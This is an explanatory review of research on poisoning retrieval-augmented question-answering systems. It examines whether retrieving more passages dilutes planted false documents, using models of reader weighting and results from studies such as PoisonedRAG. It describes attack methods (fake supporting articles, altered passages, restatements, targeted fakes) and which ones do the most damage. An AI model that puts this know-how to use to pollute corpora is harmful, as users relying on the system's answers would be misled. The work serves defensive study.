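# Does retrieving more passages protect a question-answering model from poisoned ones?

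## Readers, retrieved passages and poisoning

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a retriever picks passages from a large body of text, the corpus, and a language model, the reader, uses them to answer a question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) list Bing Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the applications in *PoisonedRAG*. Part of the appeal is that an operator can update the system by replacing documents, without retraining the model. But a false document added to the corpus can also cause the reader to give a wrong answer.

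Retrieving more passages is an obvious precaution against poisoning. One false passage makes up a fifth of what the reader receives when five are retrieved, but only a hundredth when a hundred are, so one might expect the clean passages to outweigh it. Dilution is this expected fall in the effect of a fixed number of poisoned passages as clean ones are added.

Extra passages help when they state the correct answer and the reader relies on them, but simply adding more does little. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found that two widely used readers take their answers mainly from a few highly relevant passages rather than combining everything they receive. One passage in a hundred can therefore have far more than a hundredth of the influence on the answer.

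### One question from retriever to reader

Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division. The corpus is the English Wikipedia of December 2018, split into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

The retriever scores each passage against the question. BM25, an older method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses one neural network to turn the question into a vector and another to do the same for each passage, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. Either way, the reader receives the k highest-scoring passages, where k is the context size.

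With luck, one of the retrieved passages states that the Bills won their division, the AFC East, in 1995. This is an answer-bearing passage, meaning a clean passage that states the correct answer. Others will mention the team but not the date. The reader then outputs "1995".

In one of their alterations, Chen and colleagues replaced 1995 with 1936 in that sentence. This made the passage a poisoned one, meaning that somebody planted or altered it to support a wrong answer. Neither scoring method checks whether a passage is true. The altered sentence shares as many words with the question as the original did, so it should rank about as high. If other passages still give 1995, the reader receives both dates. It may also have a date from its parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can use to answer without passages. The date it gives depends on how it combines these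 sources.

### Three ways to combine passages

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced the design called fusion-in-decoder (FiD). It has two parts. An encoder takes one passage at a time, together with its title and the question, and turns it into a sequence of vectors. The system then lays the sequences from all k passages end to end, and a decoder writes the answer from the whole. In symbols, with E for the encoder, D for the decoder and p₁ to pₖ for the passages,

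$$a = D([E(p_1); E(p_2); \dots; E(p_k)]).$$

For each word of the answer, the decoder uses cross-attention to compute a weight for every vector from every passage, then forms a weighted mixture of the vectors. Researchers can read these weights and add them up for each passage.

The encoder processes each passage separately, so its computing time grows in proportion to k rather than the square of k, which makes it practical to use a hundred passages. It also means that a true passage cannot change how the encoder represents a false one. Only the decoder combines the two, dividing its attention weight between them. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2023) point out in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* that the order of the passages makes no difference, because the encoder has no information about a passage's position in the list.

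The model that gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name keeps the passages apart for longer. In the main version by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the reader works out a probability for each possible answer from each passage on its own. The system then averages these probabilities, and the weight of a passage is the probability that the retriever assigned to it:

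$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Suppose the retriever returns three passages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. From the first, which is false, the model gives 1936 a probability of 0.9. From each of the other two, which are true, it gives 1995 a probability of 0.8. In each case it gives the other date zero probability. Weighted by retrieval probability, 1936 scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 1995 scores (0.3 + 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.40. The false date scores higher, despite the two true passages, because the retriever ranked the false passage first.

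A second version, RAG-Token, recomputes the average at every word, so one answer can draw on several passages. Lewis and colleagues found that, on a clean corpus, retrieving more documents at test time steadily improved the whole-answer version, while RAG-Token performed best with ten.

The prompted reader is the simplest kind to build but the hardest to analyse. A general language model receives the question and all k passages as text in a single prompt. Zou and colleagues used five passages by default, with models such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2. The model processes the passages as one continuous text, so its interpretation of one passage can depend on another, and no separate formula sets how much each passage counts. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how such a reader resolves conflicts between passages.

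### Why a hundred passages looked like a good idea

The hope that retrieving more passages will dilute poisoned ones comes from results on clean text, mostly on two question sets. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from real, anonymised Google queries. Annotators marked the answer, where there was one, on a Wikipedia page from the top search results. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts and gathered the evidence documents independently.

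In the form of question answering relevant here, the system gets only the question and must find its own evidence. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, prepared the open versions of the question collections that later work uses. They also noted that, unlike in some other collections, the people who asked the questions in *Natural Questions* did not already know the answers. On collections of this kind, a retriever that learns from question-answer pairs beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points.

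Those points measure exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring only capitalization, punctuation and articles.

With 100 passages, Izacard and Grave's larger FiD model reached an EM of 51.4 on *Natural Questions* and 67.6 on *TriviaQA*, ahead of the earlier systems in their comparison. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved the smaller model's performance by 3.5% on *Natural Questions* and by 6% on *TriviaQA*. By contrast, most readers that copy their answer from a passage seemed to peak at around 10 to 20 passages.

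One reason for the gain is that a longer list is more likely to contain the answer at all. Chen and colleagues counted how often the accepted answer appears somewhere in the passages that FiD receives:

| Context size (k) | *Natural Questions* | *TriviaQA* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 87.9% |

This matters a great deal for a reader that seldom answers from memory. On *Natural Questions*, only 3.4% of FiD's answers were absent from its passages. The RAG model relies on its passages slightly less. Lewis and colleagues found that it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the correct answer.

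The table also shows that the benefit of adding passages shrinks quickly. On *Natural Questions*, the four passages after the first add 24.4 percentage points, and the last eighty add 5.6. Most passages late in the list are not useful. Chen and colleagues report that, out of 100 passages, an average of only 16.7 contain the answer for *Natural Questions* and 21.5 for *TriviaQA*. The number of useful passages is probably lower, because a passage may contain the right words without supporting the answer.

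The rising curve reflects more than the number of passages. Akimoto and colleagues note that a larger k also changes the share of passages that are relevant, because relevant passages tend to rank near the top. Izacard and Grave also trained a separate reader for each context size on that curve. A reader trained on 5 passages and tested on 100 scored 37.8 on the development questions of *Natural Questions*, against 46.5 for one trained on 100. Brief further training with 100 passages raised the first reader's score to 45.0. An operator who increases k without retraining the reader may therefore not get the published gain.

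The larger problem is that results on clean text may not carry over to poisoned text. On a clean corpus, extra passages help with questions whose answers were missing from the first few passages. For a poisoned question, the true answer may already be at rank two, with the false one at rank one. Ninety more passages would then add only repetition. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023) cite the clean-corpus results as their reason for trying dilution, but when they tested it directly, they found it minimally useful or counterproductive.

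### An attacker who can edit documents

An attacker needs little access. In the version Zou and colleagues describe, the attacker cannot see the texts in the corpus, query the language model or inspect its parameters. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts, five per question by default, to a corpus of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. One of their examples is a short passage claiming that Tim Cook left Apple to become chief executive of OpenAI.

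Anyone can plant a poisoned passage by editing Wikipedia or putting up a website, and an employee may be able to add files to a company's internal collection. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Pan and colleagues also count accidental pollution, in which a language model makes a mistake and somebody publishes the text.

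Most research on attacks has studied those in which the attacker acts on the stored knowledge before any retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to April 2026 and classed 64 papers as mainly about attacks, of which 42 study attacks of this kind.

A poisoning attack succeeds only if the retriever places a false passage among the top k and the reader then gives the false answer. Increasing k affects these two steps in opposite directions. If the ranking stays the same, a longer list includes every passage in the shorter one and may add a poisoned one. For example, a false passage at rank 30 doesn't reach a reader that receives 20 passages, but it does reach one that receives 40. Exposure, the share of questions with at least one poisoned passage among the k retrieved, can therefore only stay level or rise as k grows.

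Retrieving more passages can lower the pollution rate, the share of the k passages that are poisoned. Five poisoned passages make up all of a context of five but a tenth of a context of fifty. By default, Zou and colleagues plant five texts and retrieve five, so the context can contain no clean passages at all. Results from this set-up cannot establish what happens when five of fifty passages are poisoned.

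### Lost accuracy and attacker's answers

Researchers measure the damage by the fall in EM between the clean corpus and the poisoned one, and by the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of targeted questions on which the reader gives the attacker's answer.

EM is a strict measure that undercounts correct answers more for some models than for others. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked answers to 301 of the *Natural Questions* by hand. FiD with 100 passages had an EM of 47.8, but human judges rated 64.8% of its answers correct. InstructGPT, a general language model that answered without passages or worked examples, had an EM of 12.6 but was right 71.4% of the time by human judgment. Its answers were often whole sentences, which almost never match a short accepted answer word for word. A difference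 in EM between FiD and a prompted reader may therefore reflect phrasing more than knowledge. Comparing the same reader's EM before and after poisoning is safer.

Zou and colleagues avoided EM because it would treat "Sam Altman" and a full sentence naming him as different answers. They counted an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. This rule can overcount, because it includes replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. But when they checked it against human judgment, the two success rates never differed by more than eight percentage points.

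Even with perfect scoring, the same fall in EM could occur with very different ASRs. Suppose a reader gets 50 of 100 targeted questions right on a clean corpus and 40 right after poisoning. EM has fallen by 10 points, or 20% in relative terms. The ASR could be zero, if the reader now declines to answer the ten questions it lost and none of its other wrong answers match the attacker's. It could also be 60%, if every wrong answer is the attacker's, including answers to the 50 questions the reader would have missed anyway. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between attacks on integrity, which aim to produce a chosen answer, and attacks on availability, which aim to stop the system answering. Either kind can lower EM, but ASR counts only the chosen answer.

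Retrieving more passages (a larger k) can raise exact match (EM) on a poisoned corpus simply because the reader model answers questions it would have missed at a smaller k even without an attack. The attacker's answer may still come out as often as before. A rise in EM under attack is therefore evidence that dilution protects the model only if it is compared with EM on the clean corpus at the same k, or if the attack success rate (ASR) also falls.

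## How the effect of one false passage should change with context size

A small model helps separate the ways context size can matter. Its scores are invented to illustrate the argument and do not describe any actual reader, but the model leads to predictions that experiments can check.

### Exposure and harm per exposed question

Take overall harm to be the share of questions that the reader loses because of poisoning. If the attacker only adds passages, all the harm falls on exposed questions:

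$$\text{harm}(k) = \text{exposure}(k) \times \text{harm per exposed question}(k).$$

Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, can expose more questions to a false passage while reducing the harm per exposed question. Suppose that at k = 5, 40 of 100 questions are exposed and the model gets 20 of them wrong as a result. If 70 are exposed at k = 50, the harm per exposed question must fall from 50% to below about 29% for the larger context to reduce the total number of errors caused by false passages.

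Average harm per exposed question can also fall without any question becoming safer. The 30 newly exposed questions have their poisoned passages between ranks 6 and 50, where the reader may give them little weight. If the reader still gets the original 20 questions wrong and only 3 of the new ones, harm per exposed question drops from 50% to 33%, while overall harm rises from 20% to 23%. A fair test of dilution should therefore track the same questions as k grows.

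### Weighing the passages for and against

For a single exposed question, suppose that the reader gives each passage a score and weights the passage by e raised to that score. Attention in a language model works in a similar way, through a function called softmax, which raises e to each score and divides by the total. Suppose also, as a simplification, that an answer's strength is the sum of the weights of the passages that support it.

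Let m be the number of poisoned passages, all supporting the same wrong answer, and g the number of answer-bearing passages. Let d be the gap between their scores, positive when the poisoned passages score higher. The wrong answer's share of the support is then

$$\frac{m\,e^{d}}{m\,e^{d} + g}.$$

The context size k does not appear in this formula because passages that support neither answer enlarge the softmax denominator, which reduces both answers in the same proportion. A larger k helps only by raising g, and it hurts if it also raises m.

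Chen and colleagues' average of 16.7 answer-bearing passages in a hundred, for *Natural Questions*, supplies a realistic g. With equal scores, one poisoned passage has 1/17.7 of the support, or 5.6%. At d = 2 it weighs as much as 7.4 answer-bearing passages and its share is 31%. At d = 3 it weighs as much as 20 and its share is 55%. The two answers draw level at a gap of about 2.8. Five poisoned passages, the number Zou and colleagues plant by default, would have 23% with equal scores and 69% at d = 2. (A reader that gives each passage one vote keeps d at zero.)

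Gaps of two or three are plausible. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured scores in the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that look up information in the context. The passage containing the answer scored 2 to 3 above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer, and 7 to 10 above repeated filler sentences. These gaps favoured the correct passage and no passages were poisoned, so they indicate only what gap sizes occur.

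A passage written for one particular question may well gain a similar advantage over an encyclopedia entry. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about the number of episodes in a season of the TV series *Chicago Fire*. The retriever gave the best clean passage, a note about audience ratings, a similarity score of 1.216. It gave 1.406 to a planted passage that restated the question with a false number. These scores come from the retriever, not the reader, but the planted passage is plainly the more direct answer.

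### Do neutral passages really cancel out?

The evidence supports this assumption for filler. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) asked small language models for the "secret code" of a named thing, such as a river, after placing a sentence with the code in a longer text. When the rest of the text was neutral filler, one model stayed at least 96% accurate in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Replacing the filler with the same length of statements in the same form as the code sentence, some of which gave a different code for the same thing, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21%.

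In shorter contexts, Liu compared texts with and without a rival code for the same thing. Across five models, the average fall in the log-probability of the right code was 9 to 110 times as large with at least one rival as with none. At a fixed length, the fall kept growing as rivals were added. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and the task was artificial, so these effects may not be the same size in question answering.

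Passages on the same topic do more harm than unrelated ones. Gao and colleagues filled 128,000-token contexts with varying proportions of topical passages, after removing any that contained the answer. Accuracy fell as the proportion rose, and much of the fall usually came with the first 10%. They estimated that a token in a topical passage received about 340 times as much weight as a token of filler. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with 300 fixed-length records. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated, but only 88.9% when they had the same format and described different entities.

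The formula doesn't capture this because it allows only two answers. A reader can also take a third answer from a topical passage or answer from its parametric knowledge instead. Extra clean passages could therefore lower both the attack success rate and exact match.

### When later passages score lower

Giving every answer-bearing passage the same score is generous to dilution, because those further down the list are more likely to mention the answer only incidentally. Suppose instead that each answer-bearing passage scores 0.2 less than the one before. Seventeen of them then have a combined weight of only 5.3 times that of the first. If d now measures the gap between the poisoned passage and the best answer-bearing one, the poisoned passage's share changes as follows:

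| Score gap (d) | 16.7 answer-bearing passages with equal scores | 17 with scores falling by 0.2 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.6% | 16% |
| 2 | 31% | 58% |
| 3 | 55% | 79% |

A larger context therefore helps less when scores fall down the list. Suppose a short list contains two answer-bearing passages and a list of a hundred contains seventeen, with one poisoned passage in each and d = 2. If the answer-bearing passages all score equally, the longer list cuts the poisoned passage's share from 79% to 31%. If each scores 0.2 lower than the last, the share falls only from 80% to 58%. Even an endless supply of them would not bring it below 57%, so with scores falling at this rate the poisoned passage outweighs the answer-bearing passages combined at every context size.

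An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that passage weights do fall steeply. They replaced the correct answer with a substitute in every passage that contained it, except the one to which the FiD reader gave most attention. On *Natural Questions*, the reader still gave the original answer 41.3% of the time and the substitute 33.1%. If all the passages had counted equally, the unchanged one would have had about 6% of the support. The experiment used only questions that the reader had already answered correctly, so parametric knowledge may account for some of the original answer's success, and a poisoned passage in the top position would not have that help.

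### The strongest case for dilution

There is a mathematical argument that dilution must win eventually. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, consider n items whose scores all lie within a fixed range of width δ. At the usual setting of softmax, the weight α of any one item satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

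The upper limit comes from giving the item the highest allowed score and every term in the total the lowest. Even then, the item's weight must approach zero as n grows. They call this dispersion, and prove that it affects any transformer (the standard design of language models) built from the usual layers with a fixed vocabulary, because the scores in such a model are bounded. If a constant fraction of the added passages stated the correct answer, the share of weight on a fixed number of poisoned passages would approach zero by the same limit.

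At the context sizes that question-answering systems use, however, the bound rules out very little. Veličković and colleagues measured an average range of about 5.7 in the language model Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B when the input was a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. Since e to the power of 5.7 is about 300, the limit on one item's share is 300/n. For a hundred passages of equal length, that limit is 3, which has no effect because a share cannot exceed 1. A tighter calculation, with one passage at the top of the range and the other 99 at the bottom, gives that passage 75% of the weight. With a thousand passages, it could still have 23%. These figures are upper limits, because passages retrieved for the same question are unlikely to all score at the bottom.

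Experiments also show most of the loss in accuracy well beyond a hundred items. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention unit to find the largest of up to 16 items. It was 98.6% accurate at 16 items and still 89.7% accurate at 128, but 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. A FiD reader trained and tested with a hundred passages per question doesn't face such an increase in size.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, studied a small model that picks the relevant document out of all those in its context, after training with 256 at a time. They measured how much of one layer's attention output came from the correct document:

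| Documents in context | Correct document's share |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model, chose the correct document 95.0% of the time among 500 documents and 16.2% of the time among 10,000. Dispersion is therefore a practical problem, but in contexts many times larger than those in which people have hoped to dilute poisoned passages.

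Even there it offers poor protection, because the correct document was the one that lost influence in this experiment. Dispersion reduces the weight of true and false passages by the same proportion. A model given 10,000 passages might stop giving the attacker's answer only because it can no longer find any particular answer.

Fixes for dispersion could strengthen a poisoned passage. Gollapudi and colleagues tried multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. At 10,000 documents, this raised the correct document's share of attention from 0.0018 to only 0.019. In the weighted-support model, multiplying every score by c turns a gap of d into cd. This strengthens whichever passage already scored higher, which may be the poisoned one.

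Adding passages also changes the highest score among them. Ghaffari and colleagues model the scores of competing items as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of N draws tends to rise with N, so the correct evidence needs a lead that grows roughly as

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

By this formula, going from 10 competitors to 100 raises the required lead by about 0.9σ. N is the number of items that score close enough to compete, regardless of context length.

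With poisoning, adding passages that contain the answer raises the chance that one of them matches the poisoned passage's score, but adding false or confusable passages raises the chance that one of them outscores the true ones. Both effects should be weaker than the formula suggests when a retriever ranks the candidates, because the strongest ones are already in the short list. There is little direct evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a fact surrounded by other sentences, including decoys with different values. It was right in ten out of ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences.

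### Three hypotheses and what would separate them

The dilution hypothesis is that harm per exposed question depends on the pollution rate, m/k. Su and colleagues suggest instead that harm depends mainly on the number of poisoned passages, m, at least while k is fairly small. They base this on scores that stayed almost flat when they kept one poisoned passage and added clean ones. A third hypothesis, from the weighted-support model, is that harm depends on the balance between the weight behind the false answer and the weight behind the true one.

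Each hypothesis predicts something different when an experimenter changes one thing about the passages. The table gives the predicted effect on harm per exposed question:

| Change | Pollution rate | Absolute number | Weighted support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add neutral passages | Falls | Same | Same |
| Add answer-bearing passages | Falls | Same | Falls |
| Swap neutral passages for answer-bearing ones, with k fixed | Same | Same | Falls |
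| Multiply every kind of passage by five, with the same scores | Same | Rises | Same |
| Make the poisoned passage more relevant to the question | Same | Same | Rises |

Raising k in an ordinary system is a weak test because most of the passages it adds are neutral or low-scoring, and for those the second and third hypotheses predict almost the same result. A flat curve counts against the pollution-rate hypothesis but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Separating those two requires holding the number of poisoned passages fixed and varying either the number of answer-bearing passages or the content of the poisoned one.

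## Experiments that pollute the corpus and let the retriever choose

The most realistic way to test dilution is to add false documents to a corpus, run an ordinary retriever and see how many answers change. Because the retriever selects which passages reach the reader model, a larger context size (k) can change both how many questions are exposed to false passages and how much harm those passages do per exposed question. Operators care about the overall result, but finding its cause takes some work.

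### One fake document per question

The main experiment of this kind is in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a general language model, write one fake document for each question, and added the documents to an otherwise clean corpus. One question set, NQ-1500, is a random sample of 1,500 questions from *Natural Questions*, with 21 million Wikipedia passages as the corpus. The other, CovidNews, has 1,534 questions about the pandemic in 2020, with 3.3 million news passages as the corpus.

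One CovidNews question asks what minimum effectiveness Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, hoped for in a COVID-19 vaccine. The accepted answers run from 70% to 75%, and the false answer was 50%. The fake documents were of four kinds:

- Background articles, for which GPT-3.5 received the question but no false answer to support. Any errors were its own, so these imitate accidental pollution.
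- Supporting articles, which present the chosen false answer as fact, as a fake news story would.
- Altered passages, which are genuine texts with a few details changed to fit the false answer.
- Restatements, which give the false answer repeatedly in different words and would look odd to a person.

The supporting articles were convincing. Three students tried to tell 50 of them apart from 50 Wikipedia passages, and their average accuracy was 57%.

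One fake document can supply more than one poisoned passage, because the systems split text into passages of 100 words. On NQ-1500, the supporting articles came to about 1,700 passages (1.1 per question) and the restatements to about 3,000 (2.0 per question). Fake passages still made up at most about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus and 0.1% of the news corpus.

Pan and colleagues tested two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever DPR, with two readers. The fusion-in-decoder (FiD) reader received 100 passages. GPT-3.5, as a prompted reader, received only 10 because of its input limit. The table gives exact match (EM) for each combination:

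| Questions | Retriever and reader | Clean corpus | Background articles | Supporting articles | Altered passages | Restatements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ-1500 | DPR, FiD | 49.73 | 47.40 | 42.27 | 42.80 | 30.53 |
| NQ-1500 | BM25, FiD | 41.20 | 39.27 | 32.87 | 32.40 | 14.60 |
| NQ-1500 | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 37.13 | 35.07 | 30.07 | 27.33 | 23.67 |
| NQ-1500 | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 28.20 | 28.33 | 22.60 | 19.20 | 3.53 |
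| CovidNews | DPR, FiD | 23.60 | 20.14 | 15.65 | 19.30 | 11.73 |
| CovidNews | BM25, FiD | 29.01 | 18.93 | 13.47 | 23.13 | 9.07 |
| CovidNews | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 20.47 | 16.75 | 13.75 | 15.38 | 9.32 |
| CovidNews | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 32.59 | 19.80 | 13.40 | 24.67 | 8.60 |

With DPR and FiD on NQ-1500, the three deliberate kinds of pollution reduced EM by 14% to 39% of its clean value. The largest drop was 87%, for BM25 with GPT-3.5 under restatements. Background articles did little damage on NQ-1500, presumably because GPT-3.5 often wrote the right answer. They did more damage on CovidNews, and Pan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 learned the kind of facts found in Wikipedia better than it learned the news.

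FiD read 100 passages and GPT-3.5 read 10, but the two readers differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of k. With BM25 and restatements, FiD lost 65% on NQ-1500 and GPT-3.5 lost 87%, which is consistent with dilution. With DPR the order reverses, with FiD losing 39% and GPT-3.5 losing 36%.

### Why the news questions suffered more

Most losses were larger on CovidNews, and more frequent retrieval of fake passages does not fully explain the difference. When DPR retrieved 100 passages, they included fake ones for 82% of the NQ-1500 questions but only 40% of the CovidNews questions. Yet FiD lost 15% of its EM on NQ-1500 and 34% on CovidNews.

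The clean evidence was thinner in the news corpus. Pan and colleagues looked at the 100 passages that DPR retrieved for each question:

| | NQ-1500 | CovidNews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with the answer somewhere in the 100 passages | 82.7% | 57.8% |
| Average mentions of the answer | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Average rank of the first passage with the answer | 8.1 | 17.8 |

This pattern fits the weighted-support hypothesis, under which a poisoned passage does more harm when fewer or weaker passages support the true answer. The pollution rate cannot explain it, since k was 100 in both cases and each question had only a few fake passages. But the two sets differ in other ways too. For example, the FiD reader was trained on *Natural Questions* and may have been less reliable on news.

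### The context-size sweep

Pan and colleagues then varied the number of passages and measured the fall in EM relative to the clean corpus. They found that a larger context had "minimal, if not counterproductive" effects on this fall. They attributed this to readers relying on a few highly relevant passages however many they receive, as Chen and colleagues had found.

For an operator this is a discouraging result. If the overall loss doesn't fall, retrieving more passages hasn't protected the system. But the explanation doesn't follow from the flat loss alone, because exposure was rising at the same time. Pan and colleagues report the share of questions with at least one fake passage among the first 10 and the first 100:

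| Fake text | NQ-1500, DPR | NQ-1500, BM25 | CovidNews, DPR | CovidNews, BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background articles | 63% → 93% | 58% → 83% | 25% → 49% | 49% → 65% |
| Supporting articles | 50% → 82% | 29% → 55% | 19% → 40% | 76% → 87% |
| Altered passages | 67% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 40% → 71% | 61% → 83% |
| Restatements | 49% → 77% | 97% → 99% | 55% → 76% | 94% → 98% |

(The figures for background articles count every generated passage, including those that gave the right answer.)

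For supporting articles with DPR on NQ-1500, exposure rose from 49.67% to 82.33% between the two context sizes. Overall harm is exposure multiplied by harm per exposed question, so if the relative loss was the same at both sizes, harm per exposed question must have fallen by about 40% (1 − 49.67/82.33). An overall loss curve would not show that fall.

The calculation assumes that the flat average curve also holds for this combination of retriever, questions and fake text. It also assumes that the retriever returns fake passages about as often for questions the reader would have got right as for other questions. The rate may be higher for the first group, because a question that is easy to match with a true passage is probably easy to match with a false one. The 40% therefore illustrates how much dilution could occur despite a flat curve, but nobody has measured the actual amount.

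Nor would a 40% fall prove that extra passages protected anyone. Imagine 1,000 questions that the reader answers correctly on the clean corpus, and a loss of 15% at both context sizes. At 10 passages, 497 questions are exposed and the reader loses 150 of them, or 30%. At 100 passages, 823 are exposed and it again loses 150, or 18%. Two quite different histories lead to these numbers:

| | Lost at k = 10 | Lost at k = 100, no protection | Lost at k = 100, real dilution |
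| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 497 questions exposed from the start | 150 | 150 | 91 |
| 326 questions exposed only at k = 100 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 150 |

We can't distinguish two possible cases from the overall loss, because it is the same in both. If the extra passages give no protection, the reader gets the same 150 questions wrong and ignores the fake passages that arrive late in the list. Pan and colleagues' explanation corresponds to this case. If the extra clean passages do dilute the fake ones, the reader correctly answers 59 of the original 150, but newly retrieved fake passages mislead it on 59 others.

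Each reader's curve in the sweep averages four configurations (two retrievers on two question sets), so a fall in one could cancel a rise in another. GPT-3.5 was tested on at most 10 passages, which leaves only FiD at the sizes where people have hoped for dilution. The results also include EM but not the attack success rate (ASR), so they don't show how often the attacker's answer replaced a correct one.

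### Restatements as a clearer test

The exposure problem is smallest for restatements retrieved with BM25, because fake passages already reached 97% of the NQ-1500 questions at 10 passages and exposure could hardly rise further. If the loss stayed flat for this combination, harm per exposed question fell by only about 2%, but the averaged curve doesn't show that it did stay flat.

With 100 retrieved passages, FiD lost 65% of its EM on NQ-1500 and 69% on CovidNews. The corpus contained about two restatement passages per question, which suggests a pollution rate of roughly 2% for a typical question. Even without a curve across passage counts, these losses show that any dilution between 10 and 100 passages left most of the reader's correct answers unprotected.

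A pollution rate of 2% can also do far less damage. Supporting articles, with DPR, reached a slightly larger share of the NQ-1500 questions than restatements did (82% against 77%), yet cost FiD 7.5 points of EM instead of 19.2. Part of this difference may come from the number of poisoned passages, since the restatements supplied nearly twice as many per question. The wording probably matters as well, but this comparison cannot separate the two. (In the same study, letting several readers answer from separate groups of passages and vote recovered some of the lost accuracy.)

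### When false passages push true ones out

A fake passage can do harm even if the model doesn't adopt its false claim, because it can push a true passage out of the retrieved list. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), an early study of corpus pollution, shows that this effect can be large when there are many fakes.

The researchers started with a million Wikipedia passages and questions from SQuAD, a collection whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia passages. Paid workers wrote a contradictory version of each of about 2,000 passages, and a language model made many more by changing names and phrases. In most conditions neither the workers nor the model targeted particular questions, but in the targeted condition the model replaced the answers to the test questions in the passages.

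The table shows the results for BM25 with DeBERTa-V3, a reader that copies its answer from a passage. A misleading passage is a fake one that contains a false answer to the question:

| Fake passages added | True evidence in top five | Misleading passage in top five | Misleading passage ranked first | EM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.0% | – | – | 62.3 |
| 2,023, written by people | 74.2% | 44.6% | 7.1% | 58.2 |
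| About 40,000, by people and model | 45.6% | 53.5% | 26.5% | 48.1 |
| 10,101, targeted at the questions | 45.7% | 72.9% | 46.6% | 29.5 |

The human-written fakes put a misleading passage in the top five for almost 45% of questions, but they hardly displaced the true evidence, and EM fell by only about four points. With 40,000 fakes, the share of questions with a misleading passage in the top five rose by only nine percentage points, but the true evidence dropped out for many more questions, and EM fell by another ten points.

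The targeted fakes displaced true evidence about as often as the 40,000 did, but misleading passages were more common and ranked first far more often, and EM was nearly 19 points lower. So displacement is only part of the harm, and a reader that still has the true passage may answer from the false one. The targeted fakes also reduced the same reader's EM from 67.5 to 28.9 when the retriever was ColBERT-V2, a neural model that does not rely on matching shared words.

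Retrieving more passages should work best against displacement. The targeted condition added about five fakes for each original passage. If those are the only new passages that outrank the original, it moves down by at most about five places. Retrieving ten passages would then recover every original that used to be in the top five, and retrieving a hundred would recover no more of them. Pan and colleagues added only one to three fakes per question, so a larger context had little displacement to correct.

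### Five planted texts in a context of fifty

Zou and colleagues found a much clearer benefit from a larger context, but they started from a more extreme setup, with five planted texts per question and only five retrieved passages in the context. They used PaLM 2 as the default reader and measured attack success rate (ASR).

They first varied k around this default. ASR was high up to five passages and then fell as k increased. Once k exceeded five, nearly all of the five poisoned texts were already in the context, so every further passage was clean. Exposure was already close to its maximum, so the fall in ASR reflected less harm per exposed question.

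They then tested a larger k as a defence. On HotpotQA, a question set based on Wikipedia, the results were as follows:

| Attacker's knowledge | ASR with 5 passages | ASR with 50 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not know the retriever | 99% | 41% |
| Knows the retriever's parameters | 94% | 43% |

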